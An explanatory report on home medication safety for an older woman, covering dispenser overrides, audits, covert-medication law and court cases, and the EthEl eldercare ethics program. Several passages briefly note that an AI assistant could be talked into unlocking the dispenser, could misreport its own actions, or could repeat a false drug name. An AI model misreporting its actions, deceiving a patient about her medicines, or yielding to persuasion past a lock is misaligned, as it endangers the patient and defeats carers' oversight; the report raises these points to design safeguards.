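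Scanning at home is most useful when someone fills the dispenser, because loose tablets have no barcodes. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a hospital put a muscle relaxant in the compartment for an epilepsy drug with a similar name. Nobody noticed for several days, and one patient received four wrong doses.

### Warnings that people ignore

An alert can fail because people have learned that most alerts don't matter. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on warnings that appear while doctors are prescribing. Numerous studies had found that doctors often dismiss these warnings. The review also examined whether the doctors were right to do so, which matters more than the dismissal rate. If ten of 100 alerts are important and a doctor dismisses 92, the doctor could have ignored as few as two important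 alerts or all ten.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 583 reports of events in which staff had overridden a safeguard or alert. Of these, 77% involved dispensing cabinets and 26.4% involved a high-risk drug. Such reports can't show what share of overrides cause harm, because staff seldom report harmless ones.

Out-of-date information produces needless alerts. The patient at Miller's hospital who received lorazepam despite an allergy warning had no reaction, and the medical record was inconsistent about whether the allergy was real. After several such warnings, a nurse may pay less attention to the next one, even if it is about a real penicillin allergy. At home, someone would need to correct the assistant's list of allergies as well as its list of medicines.

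ISMP recommends warnings that require a specific answer. Before a cabinet releases a paralysing drug, for example, the nurse would have to select its purpose and confirm that the patient is on a ventilator or soon will be. "Other" should not be an option. This might have stopped Vaught, because none of the options would have fitted a nervous patient waiting for a scan.

Answering questions can become routine too. In ISMP's 2026 survey, some respondents reported that nurses who skip a scan often choose the first reason on the list, which was "barcode scanner broken". That lets the nurse continue but hides the real reason from whoever reads the data. A home dispenser that asks for a reason every time a tablet is ten minutes late will collect many such answers. It would be better to ask only when the answer could change what happens next, such as when someone requests a second sleeping pill.

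A check by a second person can also become a formality. ISMP recommends that another practitioner check the drug independently when a nurse uses an override for certain medicines. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a study of intensive care units in South Africa, where observers saw nurses carry a label away from the bed and get a second signature from a colleague who hadn't checked the vial, the chart or the patient. A son who taps "approve" on his phone during a meeting would add just as little protection. A photograph of the tablets and the name of the drug would help him check, but only if he knew what the tablets should look like.

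### Checking the records

An audit compares what prescribers ordered, what the machine released and what the person took. ISMP recommends checking daily whether each override was appropriate, whether it had an order and whether someone recorded giving the drug. It also suggests looking at monthly totals by drug, user and location. These totals can reveal a pattern, such as one nurse overriding the machine every evening, even when each override seems reasonable on its own.

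A hospital system can count its overrides without being able to explain them. Drug Topics reports that a five-hospital system in Connecticut had an override rate of 0.78% in the first quarter of the 2022 financial year, below its 1% limit. But the system could link only 32.5% of those overrides to an order, and 30.9% of those for controlled drugs. Yale New Haven Health's *Medication storage technology upgrade to roll out system-wide* reports an output of more than 40,000 medications a day for the same system. If both figures use roughly the same denominator, staff made about 310 overrides a day, of which about 210 had no linked order.

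Most of the 210 were probably legitimate. Doctors may have given the orders aloud, or entered them later without anyone connecting them to the withdrawal. But an error or a theft would look the same in the data. The hospitals set a target of linking 75% from the 2023 financial year onwards and gave nurses a checklist for the end of each shift.

At the same rates, Mrs Alder's four tablets a day would lead to about 11 overrides a year, seven or eight of them unexplained. Her son could ask about each one soon afterwards, while people still remember why the dispenser was open.

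Counting the stock is a separate check. For each drug, the number remaining should equal the last count, plus any added, minus any released. If Mrs Alder's dispenser held 28 sleeping pills and has recorded nine releases, it should contain 19. If her son finds 18, one came out unrecorded or someone miscounted at the start. He should count any tablets left in cups or drawers separately, because the machine released them but she didn't take them.

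A tablet count can be correct even when doses were wrong, because mistakes can cancel out. If a tablet jams in the dispenser one day and two come out the next, the patient misses one dose and doubles another, but the count at the end of the week is still right. Counting also won't detect the wrong drug in the right quantity, so somebody has to compare the tablets with the label on the pharmacy's box.

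Audits work only if someone has the job of reading the results. One American hospital's April 2019 policy made the pharmacy director and the head of quality responsible for tracking override audits. When inspectors visited the next month, staff described the number of overrides as "voluminous" and admitted that nobody had been monitoring them.

Feedback from a reader can change practice. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* includes a New York study of drugs that patients with weak kidneys need in lower doses. On the participating wards, 23.2% of doses were initially too high. The share fell to 17.3% when nurses received feedback from a reporting system and to 16.8% when pharmacists did, while it rose slightly in the rest of the hospital. The improvement was useful, but about one dose in six was still too high.

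### Care-home records

Care homes often have no dispensing cabinet, and staff rely on a medicines administration record, a chart with a space for each dose. Under English guidance, staff should sign only after the resident has taken the medicine and should explain any missed dose. Medicines given covertly require further records. A completed chart therefore includes a statement from someone who was present, which a dispenser's log usually lacks.

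The value of a medicines chart depends on when the carer signs it. A carer who fills it in at the end of the round is relying on memory, and one who signs while taking tablets out of the pack is signing before the resident has swallowed them. The chart will look perfect in both cases. An electronic record that timestamps each entry can reveal the problem, for example if it shows 20 residents on two floors taking their tablets within the same minute.

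There is less evidence on how to improve these records than on how to improve hospital records. The 2025 review of nurses' interventions excluded care homes. Hospital methods may also need more staff than a care home has at night, when the only person allowed to give medicines may be one trained carer with no colleague to act as a witness.

A home assistant could record the reason for a missed dose, which is the chart's most useful feature. "Not taken" could mean that Mrs Alder was asleep, felt sick, was in hospital or had decided against the tablet. A carer who chooses one of these reasons and adds a few words gives the GP information to act on.

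### Who may override at home

Hospital staff usually use an override to get a drug to a patient before the paperwork is ready. People at home rarely need to do this. Mrs Alder's prescriptions already exist, and none of her four drugs is an emergency treatment that she might suddenly need more of. The most likely good reason to bypass her dispenser is that it has jammed or lost power and she can't get the dose that is due. The override should therefore release only a scheduled dose that hasn't come out.

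Medicines for emergencies, such as a spray for angina, should be kept outside the locked dispenser so that someone having chest pain doesn't need the assistant's approval to use the spray.

The following rules assume that Mrs Alder has agreed to the lock and to who will be told about her medicines. A pharmacist would need to adapt the rules to the exact drugs.

| Medicine | Permitted override | Who may do it | Who hears about it |
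|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant | Today's dose, if it is certain that none came out | Son or carer, after speaking to a pharmacist | Pharmacist, at once |
| Diabetes tablet | Today's dose, if she is eating normally | Son or carer | Pharmacist, the same day |
| Blood pressure tablet | Today's dose, unless she is dizzy or has fallen | Son or carer | Pharmacist, the same day |
| Sleeping pill | Tonight's pill if she wants it, never a second | Son or carer | Pharmacist, at the weekly review; GP if she keeps asking for more |

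The assistant doesn't appear in the third column. It can explain the rules, take a request and call someone, but the lock would be pointless if people could talk the language model into opening the dispenser. Ordinary software should enforce the limits, regardless of what anyone tells the assistant.

A key to the whole dispenser also gives access to weeks of tablets. Hospitals reduce a similar risk by keeping some dangerous drugs in sealed kits and by limiting stock. The Pennsylvania article describes a nurse who misread a label and thought she needed ten vials of calcium. The cabinet held only six, so she phoned a pharmacist for more, who caught the mistake. Mrs Alder's pharmacist could supply one day's tablets in a sealed, labelled pack for a neighbour to keep. If the dispenser fails, the neighbour can bring the pack, and the broken seal will show that someone has used it.

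The pharmacist's workload is a serious obstacle. If a pharmacy looked after 200 homes like this one and each had 11 overrides a year, it would have about six to investigate every day, besides refusals and failed counts. Some would take a minute and others several phone calls. Before relying on the pharmacy to investigate, a family should find out whether anyone there has time.

### A week in Mrs Alder's log

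This invented log continues the week in which Mrs Alder left her tablets by the phone on Tuesday and refused one on Thursday and Friday. Her son loaded 28 blood pressure tablets on Monday, before the first dose. The table leaves out uneventful releases.

| Time | Event | Basis for the entry | Current order? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 08:02 | Three morning tablets released | Sensor in the chute | Yes | None |
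| Tue 09:04 | Mrs Alder reports finding the tablets by the phone and taking them | Her statement | Yes | None |
| Thu 08:10 | Blood pressure tablet declined because she nearly fell after Wednesday's dose | Her statement; carer put the tablet aside | Yes | Pharmacist told the GP |
| Fri 08:15 | Same tablet declined because she thinks it is her late husband's; feverish and muddled | Carer's note; carer put the tablet aside | Yes | GP visited and paused the tablet at 14:00 |
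| Sat 08:00 | Three morning tablets released; she takes them all | Sensor; her statement | Not for the blood pressure tablet | Pharmacist found the mismatch at 09:30, phoned her and corrected the schedule |
| Sat 22:50 | Second sleeping pill requested; dispenser stays locked | Lock record | No | Pharmacist to raise it with the GP if it happens again |
| Sun 08:05 | Dispenser jams; son opens it with the key and takes out two tablets | Lock sensor; son's note | Yes | Son called the pharmacist first; pharmacist matched both tablets to orders |
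| Sun 17:00 | 22 blood pressure tablets in the dispenser and two put aside | Son's count | Not applicable | Agrees with six releases and two refusals |

Saturday morning's entry is the most important. The release matched the dispenser's schedule, but the pharmacist noticed the mistake because the fourth column is based on the GP's current orders. Mrs Alder took one tablet of a medicine her doctor had paused, and without the audit she might have kept taking it for weeks. A dispenser that checked for changes before each release could have prevented that first dose too.

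The third column separates sensor readings from people's statements. Anyone reading Tuesday's entries can see that the only evidence that Mrs Alder took the tablets is her own statement.

An AI agent can misreport its own actions, so sensors and ordinary software that the AI model can't control should keep the record. The assistant can still write a summary for the son, as long as he can open the original entries.

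The log should also record when somebody last read it. If the pharmacist hasn't opened it for three days, the system can notify a deputy, and the son will know that he can't assume all is well just because nobody has called.

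## Covert medication: court rulings, guidance and surveys

Covert medication means giving a medicine in disguise, without the person's knowledge or consent. For example, when someone keeps refusing a tablet, a carer may be tempted to hide it in their food. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Covert administration of medicines*, an NHS guide, extends the term to any medicine the person doesn't know about, such as a skin patch that a carer applies without the person noticing. Stirring a crushed tablet into yoghurt for someone who has trouble swallowing isn't covert if they know the tablet is there.

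### Arguments for and against

The best reason to give someone medicine covertly is to prevent serious harm when they can't understand the risk of refusing it. In 2014, carers at an English care home began covertly giving medicines to a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom the courts call AG. The medicines included thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and going without it could have made her severely ill, according to CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017). AG usually refused her medicines, but if she couldn't understand the danger, her refusal didn't mean she had chosen to accept it.

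Hiding a medicine can also avoid force. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* gives the argument that it is far less intrusive than holding a patient down for an injection. This argument matters on a psychiatric ward, where staff might otherwise inject the patient by force, but it is weaker in a private home. Nobody would hold Mrs Alder down to give her a blood pressure tablet, so the alternative is usually that she goes without it.

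Saving time is a worse reason to hide medicines. *Medication administration in aged care facilities*, a systematic review, reports that hiding them can seem less invasive and less time-consuming than coercing residents who refuse. A busy carer could easily start giving tablets covertly to people who would have taken them willingly after a short wait.

The main objection to covert medication is that it deceives people about what is going into their own bodies, and they may find out. At an *Annual Meeting of the Association of Medical Officers of Asylums and Hospitals*, Victorian asylum doctors discussed a colleague's system of putting laxatives in patients' cakes, tea and coffee. The president had seen "very disastrous consequences" when patients noticed the odd taste and concluded that someone was trying to poison them. The NHS guide still lists the risk that a person will refuse food or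 drink because she thinks it contains medicine. If she is frail, not eating may harm her more than missing the medicine.

Hiding sedatives is a further worry because a drug that keeps a resident quiet also makes life easier for staff, and a resident who doesn't know she is taking it can't connect it with her drowsiness or complain about it.

Hiding a tablet also prevents a refusal that could reveal a problem. Mrs Alder declined her blood pressure tablet on Thursday because she had nearly fallen after the previous dose. If her carer had crushed it into her porridge, she would have kept taking a drug that may have been making her dizzy, and her GP wouldn't have heard about the near fall.

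### How often it happens, and how often anyone authorises it

The surveys all indicate that covert medication is common in dementia care, but they don't give a good estimate of how many people receive it. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* cites a survey published in 2000, in which 71% of 34 English hospital and residential settings for people with dementia hid medicines in food. This figure counts settings, so a home that did this to one resident counts the same as a home that did it to thirty.

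*Adult Patients with Difficulty Swallowing Oral Dosage Forms* describes a study of 1,943 residents, 23.3% of whom received at least one drug mixed into food or drink. The study did not count how many were deceived, but some presumably knew, so the share whom staff deceived was probably lower. The study also found that 10% of residents received a medicine that someone had altered inappropriately, for example by crushing a tablet that should stay whole.

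In *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) examined how well one large mental health trust in London followed the rules. They used software to search patients' notes for "covert" near both "medication" and words such as "given" or "took". They then read the records and confirmed that 43 patients had received covert medication from the trust.

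Of these 43, 41 (95%) had both a capacity assessment and a best interests meeting on record. Staff had asked a pharmacist about 33 of them (77%). For the other ten, nobody had documented a pharmacist's advice on whether the medicine would still work and be safe in food.

These results are good, but the audit could find only patients whose notes mentioned covert medication. A nurse who hides a tablet without telling anyone is unlikely to have written it down or called a meeting. Majkic and colleagues cite an earlier international review in which one member of staff had often made the decision alone, and the audit can't show how often that still happens.

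Smaller pieces of evidence are mixed on how well covert medication is documented. Hammed, Kinch and Rajamani (2024), in *Monitoring Initiation and Administration of Covert Medication(s) for Service Users*, checked the records of 21 patients on a dementia ward in Nottinghamshire and found more documented discussion of covert plans than in the ward's previous audit, completed in January 2021. Mills & Reeve's *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity in care home settings* (2024) describes a nursing home that inspectors rated inadequate, partly because they couldn't always find capacity assessments and best interests decisions for its covert medicines.

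A search found no survey of how often families hide medicines in private homes. The London audit found one family doing this without any professional input, but it wasn't designed to look for such cases. *Family Caregiver Strategies to Manage Medication Refusals* (Bratches, Stockdill and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 63 Americans caring for relatives with dementia, describes resistance to medicines as common. Some relatives get round this resistance by misdescribing the medicine. In *Exploration of family caregivers’ experiences on coping in dementia care in Ghana*, a son explained that his mother disliked Ghanaian medicines, so he arranged for someone to help him pass them off as imported. He also told her they would make her look young and pretty.

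### The procedure in England and Wales

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) says covert medication is likely to be appropriate only if the person actively refuses the medicine, lacks the capacity to understand the consequences of refusing, and needs the medicine for their health and wellbeing. Someone with capacity can refuse even a life-saving drug. According to the NHS guide, overriding that decision would be trespass to the person, a civil wrong.

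The guidance sets out roughly this order:

1. **Find out why she refuses.** The tablets may be too large, or there may be too many of them. The prescriber should stop any medicine she doesn't need and consider a liquid or a different drug that she would accept.
2. **Assess her capacity.** A competent person assesses whether she can make this particular decision now, and records the result.
3. **Hold a best interests meeting.** The prescriber, a pharmacist, care staff and a relative or advocate discuss each medicine separately. They consider doing nothing as well as hiding it.
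4. **Authorise the method.** The pharmacist advises whether the medicine can safely go into food, and the prescriber gives permission, preferably in writing.
5. **Write a plan.** It states how to give each medicine, what to do if she refuses the food, and what to do if she regains capacity. Staff then record every covert dose and every failed attempt.
6. **Review it.** The team reconsiders the plan at set intervals, and whenever a dose changes, someone adds a medicine or her capacity returns.

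In an emergency, the prescriber, carers and family can have a quicker discussion and meet formally as soon as possible afterwards. According to NICE's *A quick guide for care home managers and home care managers*, an independent mental capacity advocate can give a view of the person's interests if they have no relatives, friends or attorney to support them.

A pharmacist's advice matters because crushing a medicine or mixing it with food or drink can change its effect. The CQC gives the example of a tablet that should release its drug over 24 hours. Crushing it can release the whole dose at once, so a carer who crushes a correctly prescribed tablet to hide it could cause an overdose. Majkic and colleagues note that milk reduces the absorption of iron and some antibiotics, so a carer who hid them in milk would deceive the patient for little benefit.

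"Best interests" under the Mental Capacity Act covers more than health. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity, and must consult the people who care for her where practicable. A tablet that is good for her physically may therefore not be in her best interests if giving it means lying to her every day about something she has always felt strongly about.

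On Friday, Mrs Alder was feverish and thought the blood pressure tablet belonged to her late husband. She may well have lacked capacity that morning, but hiding the tablet would have been hard to justify because she would probably recover capacity within days and missing a dose or two would do little harm. When her GP looked into the refusals, which was the first step of the procedure, he paused the tablet.

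If the people at the meeting can't agree, the case should go to the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people who lack capacity. Its rulings depend heavily on the facts of each case. In a 2016 case, the court allowed carers to deceive a woman so that she would receive her medication (Ruck Keene, *Court of Protection approves administration of medication by deception*). But in 2021 it ruled that nobody should force or trick an 86-year-old woman with dementia into having the Covid vaccine (Local Government Lawyer, *Senior judge declines to order Covid vaccination of 86 year old woman*, 2021).

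### AG v BMBC

AG's case shows how a covert medication plan can grow after people have agreed to it. In October 2014 a council's memory team found her living in squalor, with no food in the house. After a fall and a hospital stay, she moved to a care home. She lacked the capacity to decide where to live, so the council authorised the home to keep her there for 12 months under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the legal checks that apply when a care home or hospital confines someone who can't consent.

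The home's manager told AG's social worker and the council's assessor that staff were giving AG her medicines covertly. The assessor didn't think this was relevant to the authorisation and attached no conditions. A judge learned of the covert medication only because of a court case, brought in July 2015, about whether AG could go home.

Staff first hid thyroxine and promethazine, which has a sedative effect. In February 2015 the GP prescribed diazepam, a stronger sedative, and staff hid that too.

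Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* quotes the judgment at length. District Judge Bellamy made no formal findings of fact but concluded that several things appeared to be missing:

- proper consideration of whether to hide the promethazine
- any message to the council or to AG's official representative about the diazepam
- any review, or plan for a review, of the decision to hide medicines at all
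- any relative, representative or social worker among the people who made that decision

Everyone in the case accepted that the original decision had been necessary, and the sedatives appeared to have done AG no harm. But the reason for hiding thyroxine, that she could have become seriously ill without it, had also been used to justify hiding two other drugs. Nobody had asked whether she would come to comparable harm without diazepam, or whether the benefit justified sedating her in secret.

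The judge's guidance calls for full consultation with family and professionals, and for any authorisation to mention covert medicines clearly. An authorisation lasting more than six months should provide for regular reviews, possibly monthly. Any change to a covert medicine should also trigger a review. *Covert Medication* (Weatherill, 2016) highlights the home's duty to report changes in the drug, its strength or its dose. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the current guidance contains most of the same requirements.

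AG counted as deprived of her liberty because the home supervised her continuously and she wasn't free to leave, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that test on 2 June 2026. Assessors must now weigh many factors, including how the restrictions affect the person and whether she objects, according to the government's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026). The document lists sedating drugs as a possible restriction, and covert medication of someone who objects to her medicine as a possible sign that she objects to the arrangements.

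AG might still qualify under the new approach, but the government expects far fewer authorisations overall. A resident who likes her home and refuses only her thyroid tablet may no longer have one. The Mental Capacity Act would still require a best interests decision, but without an authorisation she would lose the outside reviews that come with it.

### The case of A

The other leading case concerns a woman the courts call A, who was 25 at the time of the 2024 rulings and had a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy. Despite her age, her case is useful because the judgments cover a covert medication plan from beginning to end.

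The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024) concerns a woman, A, who at 18 hadn't gone through puberty because her ovaries didn't produce the hormones needed for it. She refused hormone treatment, and a judge found that her mother had either failed to encourage her to take it or actively discouraged her. In April 2019 the court moved A to a care home, and in June 2020 it suspended all contact with her mother, but A still refused the treatment.

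In September 2020, the judge allowed the home to give A the hormones covertly. The court had excluded A's mother from the hearing. Each day from that December, staff offered A the tablets and, after she refused, crushed them into her food. The daily offer also deceived her, because it led her to believe that staff were respecting her refusal.

By 2022 A had gone through puberty and needed only a maintenance dose. Mr Justice Poole took over the case, told A's mother what had happened and asked the council and the NHS trust to plan a move to open treatment. They never did, and the council later explained that the team caring for A didn't think it was in her interests to stop.

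In March 2024 the judge ruled that A should go home, that the covert doses should end, and that someone should tell her the truth, whether or not she then agreed to take the hormones. He had to weigh this against the medical risks. Her doctor expected that without treatment she would lose about 20% of her bone density and her risk of heart and circulatory disease would rise by at least 88%. The judge asked for the absolute risk, but the doctor couldn't give it. This matters because an 88% increase would raise a 1% risk to 1.9% but a 10% risk to nearly 19%.

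The judge weighed those risks against A's confinement, her separation from her mother and the deception itself, all of which might have to last for the rest of her life. The balance had also shifted since 2020, because the hormones had achieved their main purpose and that effect was irreversible.

The hardest question was whether to tell A that she was being medicated covertly. The doctor compared telling her to deliberately stepping on a landmine when it might be possible to find a way through the minefield. The judge thought there was no safe way to keep the secret, because a single mistake by one person could reveal it, and that it would be better for A to learn the truth in a planned conversation than by accident.

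A rough calculation supports him. The covert doses went on for about 1,300 days. If the chance of a slip that revealed the secret had been one in a thousand each day, the chance of at least one slip would have been 73% over that time and 97% over ten years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and A hadn't found out. But at any constant daily risk, the chance that a lifelong secret will have come out keeps rising with time.

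The council and the Official Solicitor, who represented A's interests, appealed. They argued, among other things, that the judge had acted too soon, had surprised them with an outcome nobody had asked for, and was wrong to think A was likely to find out. In May 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. It considered the process less than ideal but not unfair, and found the judge's reasoning strongly persuasive.

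Mr Justice Poole had also observed that people should plan how and when covert medication will end before they start it. The case was said to be the first on covert medication to reach the Court of Appeal. That court declined to issue general guidance, so his advice, though sensible, is not a general rule from the higher court.

Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist, observed the next hearing, in June, and describes the plan for ending the deception. On the first day, staff would tell A only that she was going home. On the second, after she had eaten that day's dose, they would tell her about the covert medicine and promise that it had stopped. The third day would be for her questions, and she would go home on the fourth. The judge also offered to write her a letter explaining that a court had made these decisions.

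A went home on 5 July. In another report, on an October hearing, Martin (2024) records that A was taking the hormones every day by choice, which the judge had thought unlikely. Her mother's barrister told the court that her mother had persuaded her within a day, after everyone else had failed for five years, but the judge was cautious about that account.

The evidence that A began taking the tablets willingly is not conclusive, as it came mainly from her mother, whom the court had earlier found unreliable on this subject. A blood test in September didn't show the expected hormone levels, although a doctor advised that A's illness at the time could explain this. A did take the tablets during eight days in hospital. It is also impossible to tell whether being told the truth, going home or being back with her mother changed her mind, as all three happened within a week.

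The ending would be different for many people with dementia. A could take in the news over several days and ask questions about it, but someone with severe memory loss might forget the explanation by evening and be just as upset when she heard it again. Her covert plan could end in other ways, for example if the prescriber stops the medicine or she starts accepting it from a different carer. Those who approve the plan can still decide at the start when to next try offering the tablet openly and what to say if she asks what is in her food.

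### Secrecy in Australian aged care

*Chemical restraint as behavioural euthanasia* examines seven cases from Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a public inquiry. In four of them, staff gave residents drugs to change their behaviour without the family's knowledge and consent. One relative heard from a nurse that a resident was "on some new drugs", and learned only by asking that the drug was risperidone, an antipsychotic. Another family became suspicious, asked to see the charts and found the same drug listed.

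In these accounts, staff kept the drugs secret from relatives, some of whom held medical power of attorney, but didn't necessarily hide tablets in food. Similarly, nobody told AG's representative about her diazepam. The judge could at least compare the home with English guidance, whereas *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* reports that aged care homes typically have to write their own policies on covert medication. It is also unclear from the aged care workers' accounts whether they hid medicines only from people who lacked capacity, or whether they asked for authorisation each time.

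The Australian families found out by visiting, noticing a change and reading the charts. A daughter who follows her mother's care through an app could check the records more easily, but only if the app names each drug. If it showed only "All medicines taken", she could not see that an antipsychotic had been added.

### When a machine gives the medicine

These rulings and guidelines don't mention AI assistants. The table applies the NHS guide's definition to four examples, so its answers are inferences from the rules, not settled law.

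| Example | What Mrs Alder knows | Is it covert? |
|---|---|---|
| A dispenser adds a new drug to her morning tablets without announcing it | That she is taking tablets, but not that one is new | Yes, unless someone has already told her |
| An assistant calls her sleeping pill a vitamin | That she is taking a tablet, but not that it is a sedative | Yes |
| A robot stirs a crushed tablet into her soup | Nothing about the medicine | Yes |
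| A dispenser locks away her sleeping pills and tells her so | What is inside and why she can't have it yet | No, but it restricts her |

An unannounced change is probably the most likely of these, because it can happen without anyone intending it. A GP prescribes a new drug, the pharmacy updates the schedule, her son taps "accept" on his phone, and the next morning four tablets drop into the cup instead of three. Each may assume that another has told her. If the drug is the same but comes from a new manufacturer, she has already agreed to take it, but she should still hear why the tablet has changed colour. If her GP explained the new drug on Monday and she has forgotten by Wednesday, nobody has hidden it, and the assistant can tell her again. For the first few weeks, it could name the new tablet each time it is dispensed.

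Calling the sleeping pill a vitamin disguises it as effectively as hiding it in soup. If a relative typed the false name once, the assistant would repeat it every night. The false name could also mislead people who need to know what the pill is. If Mrs Alder goes into hospital and tells the doctor that she takes three medicines and a vitamin, the doctor may give her another sedative on top of the one she doesn't know about.

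To hide medicine in Mrs Alder's soup, the robot would need the whole procedure, from the capacity assessment to the prescriber's authorisation. Even then, a carer could notice more easily than the robot if she ate only half the bowl, and so got roughly half the dose, or gave the rest to a visitor, who would then take the remaining medicine. The CQC allows a covert plan for someone with fluctuating capacity to be used only while they lack capacity. A robot following a timetable would keep giving Mrs Alder the medicine when she had capacity, so a person would have to judge her capacity before each dose.

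A talking assistant also makes covert medication harder to keep secret. If Mrs Alder asks what is in her soup, it can lie, avoid the question or tell her. It might also read out the medicines log to anyone who asks. A's carers had to keep one secret on a staffed unit, whereas a household assistant has to answer whatever she asks at any hour. Families with a properly authorised covert plan would do better to have people carry it out without involving the assistant.

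Relatives who skip the procedure take a legal risk too. The Mental Capacity Act protects people who care for someone lacking capacity if they follow its rules. Mental Capacity Law and Policy suggests that people who give medicines covertly without following those rules would lose that protection. This reasoning applies whether a person or a machine puts the tablet in the food.

Using a locked dispenser is more honest, because Mrs Alder can see the lock, object to it and ask someone to change it. If she has capacity, she must still agree to it. If she lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must consider whether a less restrictive option would work, such as keeping only a few days' tablets in the house. One locked box is unlikely to amount to a deprivation of liberty, especially as the new test sets a higher threshold at home than elsewhere.

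Using the lock is honest only if the messages about it are true. If her son blocked the sleeping pill from his phone and the screen told her that no medicine was due tonight, she would go without a prescribed drug because of a false statement. This would deceive her about her treatment, though it wouldn't be covert medication, since she would receive nothing. The screen could instead tell her that her son has blocked the pill and give her the pharmacist's number.

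## Ethical arguments about refusal, pressure and reporting

Most people who refuse a medicine do so openly. Suppose Mrs Alder, with no carer present, tells her household assistant that she won't take her blood pressure tablet because she nearly fell after the last one. She has capacity and knows what the tablet is for. The assistant could try to get her to take the tablet, accept her answer, or base its response on her capacity and the likely harm.

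### Three answers to one refusal

One argument for making sure Mrs Alder takes the dose is that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. She feels the dizziness but can't tell whether the medicine has prevented a stroke, so at breakfast she may well give the side effect too much weight. She also agreed to the prescription, and she may have accepted the assistant precisely so that it would hold her to the plan on mornings when she didn't feel like taking the medicine.

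This argument assumes that the tablet is doing her good. Suppose that a year of daily tablets lowers her risk of a stroke by half a percentage point, or about one in 73,000 for each tablet. If today's tablet makes her dizzy enough to raise her risk of a serious fall this morning by one in 10,000, it is about seven times as likely to hurt her as to help her. These figures are invented, but the benefit of a preventive drug does build up slowly, while a fall does its harm at once. The same arithmetic is a reason not to stop the tablets without telling anyone, because after a year she would lose the whole half point. She can reasonably skip today's dose, but somebody should ring the GP.

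Those who would respect the refusal say that the decision is hers even if she misjudges the risks, because it is her body and she is the one who will fall or have the stroke. She also knows how she felt in the bathroom on Wednesday, and the prescriber doesn't. If every refusal leads to an argument, she may start saying yes and putting the tablet in the bin, and then nobody will hear about the dizziness.

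But accepting a refusal without discussing it can amount to neglect. Mrs Alder may believe that her only choice is between this tablet and none, when her GP could lower the dose or try another drug. Telling her this leaves the decision with her. The anticoagulant is a harder case. If she understood the risk and refused that too, respecting her choice would mean accepting that she might have a stroke her son considers preventable.

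The third answer distinguishes a skipped vitamin from a skipped anticoagulant, and a clear-headed refusal from one made during a fever. But someone has to judge capacity, and a worried person can easily treat the refusal itself as a sign of incapacity. If the required proof of capacity rises with the danger, Mrs Alder may be free to decide only when the decision hardly matters. A better version would send someone to talk to her sooner when the danger is greater, but still leave the decision to her if she understands it.

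### How EthEl weighs a refusal

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, turned the third answer into a program called EthEl, short for Ethical Eldercare System. It relies on what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case.

In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson score each possible action on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to prevent harm and to promote the patient's welfare. Scores range from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe.

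| Doctor's action | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Welfare | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try again to persuade him | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the scores favours trying again, but Anderson and Anderson report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of EthEl by ethicists, explains the system by adding up its scores, which would give the wrong answer in this case.

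EthEl applies a rule to the scores instead of adding them. A machine-learning program derived the rule from the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 types of case that the scoring scheme allows, and the rule also gave the right answer for the other 14. Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The antibiotic patient's decision is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it.

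The result of 14 correct out of 14 is less impressive than it sounds, because all 18 types combine the same few scores and the correct answers came from a single discussion between two ethicists, which the researchers took to represent a consensus. Someone must also decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous before the rule can be applied, and that is often the hardest part.

The medication version treats notifying an overseer as the equivalent of the doctor's second attempt. The overseer, typically a doctor, enters five things for each medicine:

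- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that could result from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to develop
- the most good the medicine could do
- how long it would take for that benefit to be lost

The scores for harm and lost benefit change over time. EthEl issues a reminder once the rule ranks reminding above waiting. It accepts a refusal as long as the rule ranks leaving the patient alone highest, and notifies the overseer when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the researchers put the program into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could bring the medicine to a patient and email the overseer.

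### Mrs Alder's tablet in numbers

Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives a later rule for notifying. The program compares the scores for notifying and not notifying, and notifies if doing so is better by at least 1 point on preventing harm or at least 3 points on benefit. A further clause covers cases in which notifying lowers the autonomy score by no more than 1 point. It doesn't apply here because the difference is 2 points: notifying scores −1 on autonomy and not notifying scores +1.

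Suppose Mrs Alder's GP enters "some harm" after 48 hours and "some lost benefit" after 24 hours, each worth 1 point, and that the scores change at a steady rate. For each duty, the score for notifying rises from 0 to +1 while the score for not notifying falls from 0 to −1.

| Time since the 8 a.m. dose was due | Advantage of notifying: harm | Advantage of notifying: benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
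| 0 hours | 0 | 0 | Accept the refusal |
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 1 | Accept the refusal |
| 24 hours | 1 | 2 | Notify the GP |

EthEl would therefore leave her alone on Thursday and email the GP at eight on Friday morning. For an anticoagulant whose harm developed in 12 hours, it would notify the GP after six hours. This part of the design is sensible because it avoids reporting every late tablet and reacts faster when delay is more dangerous.

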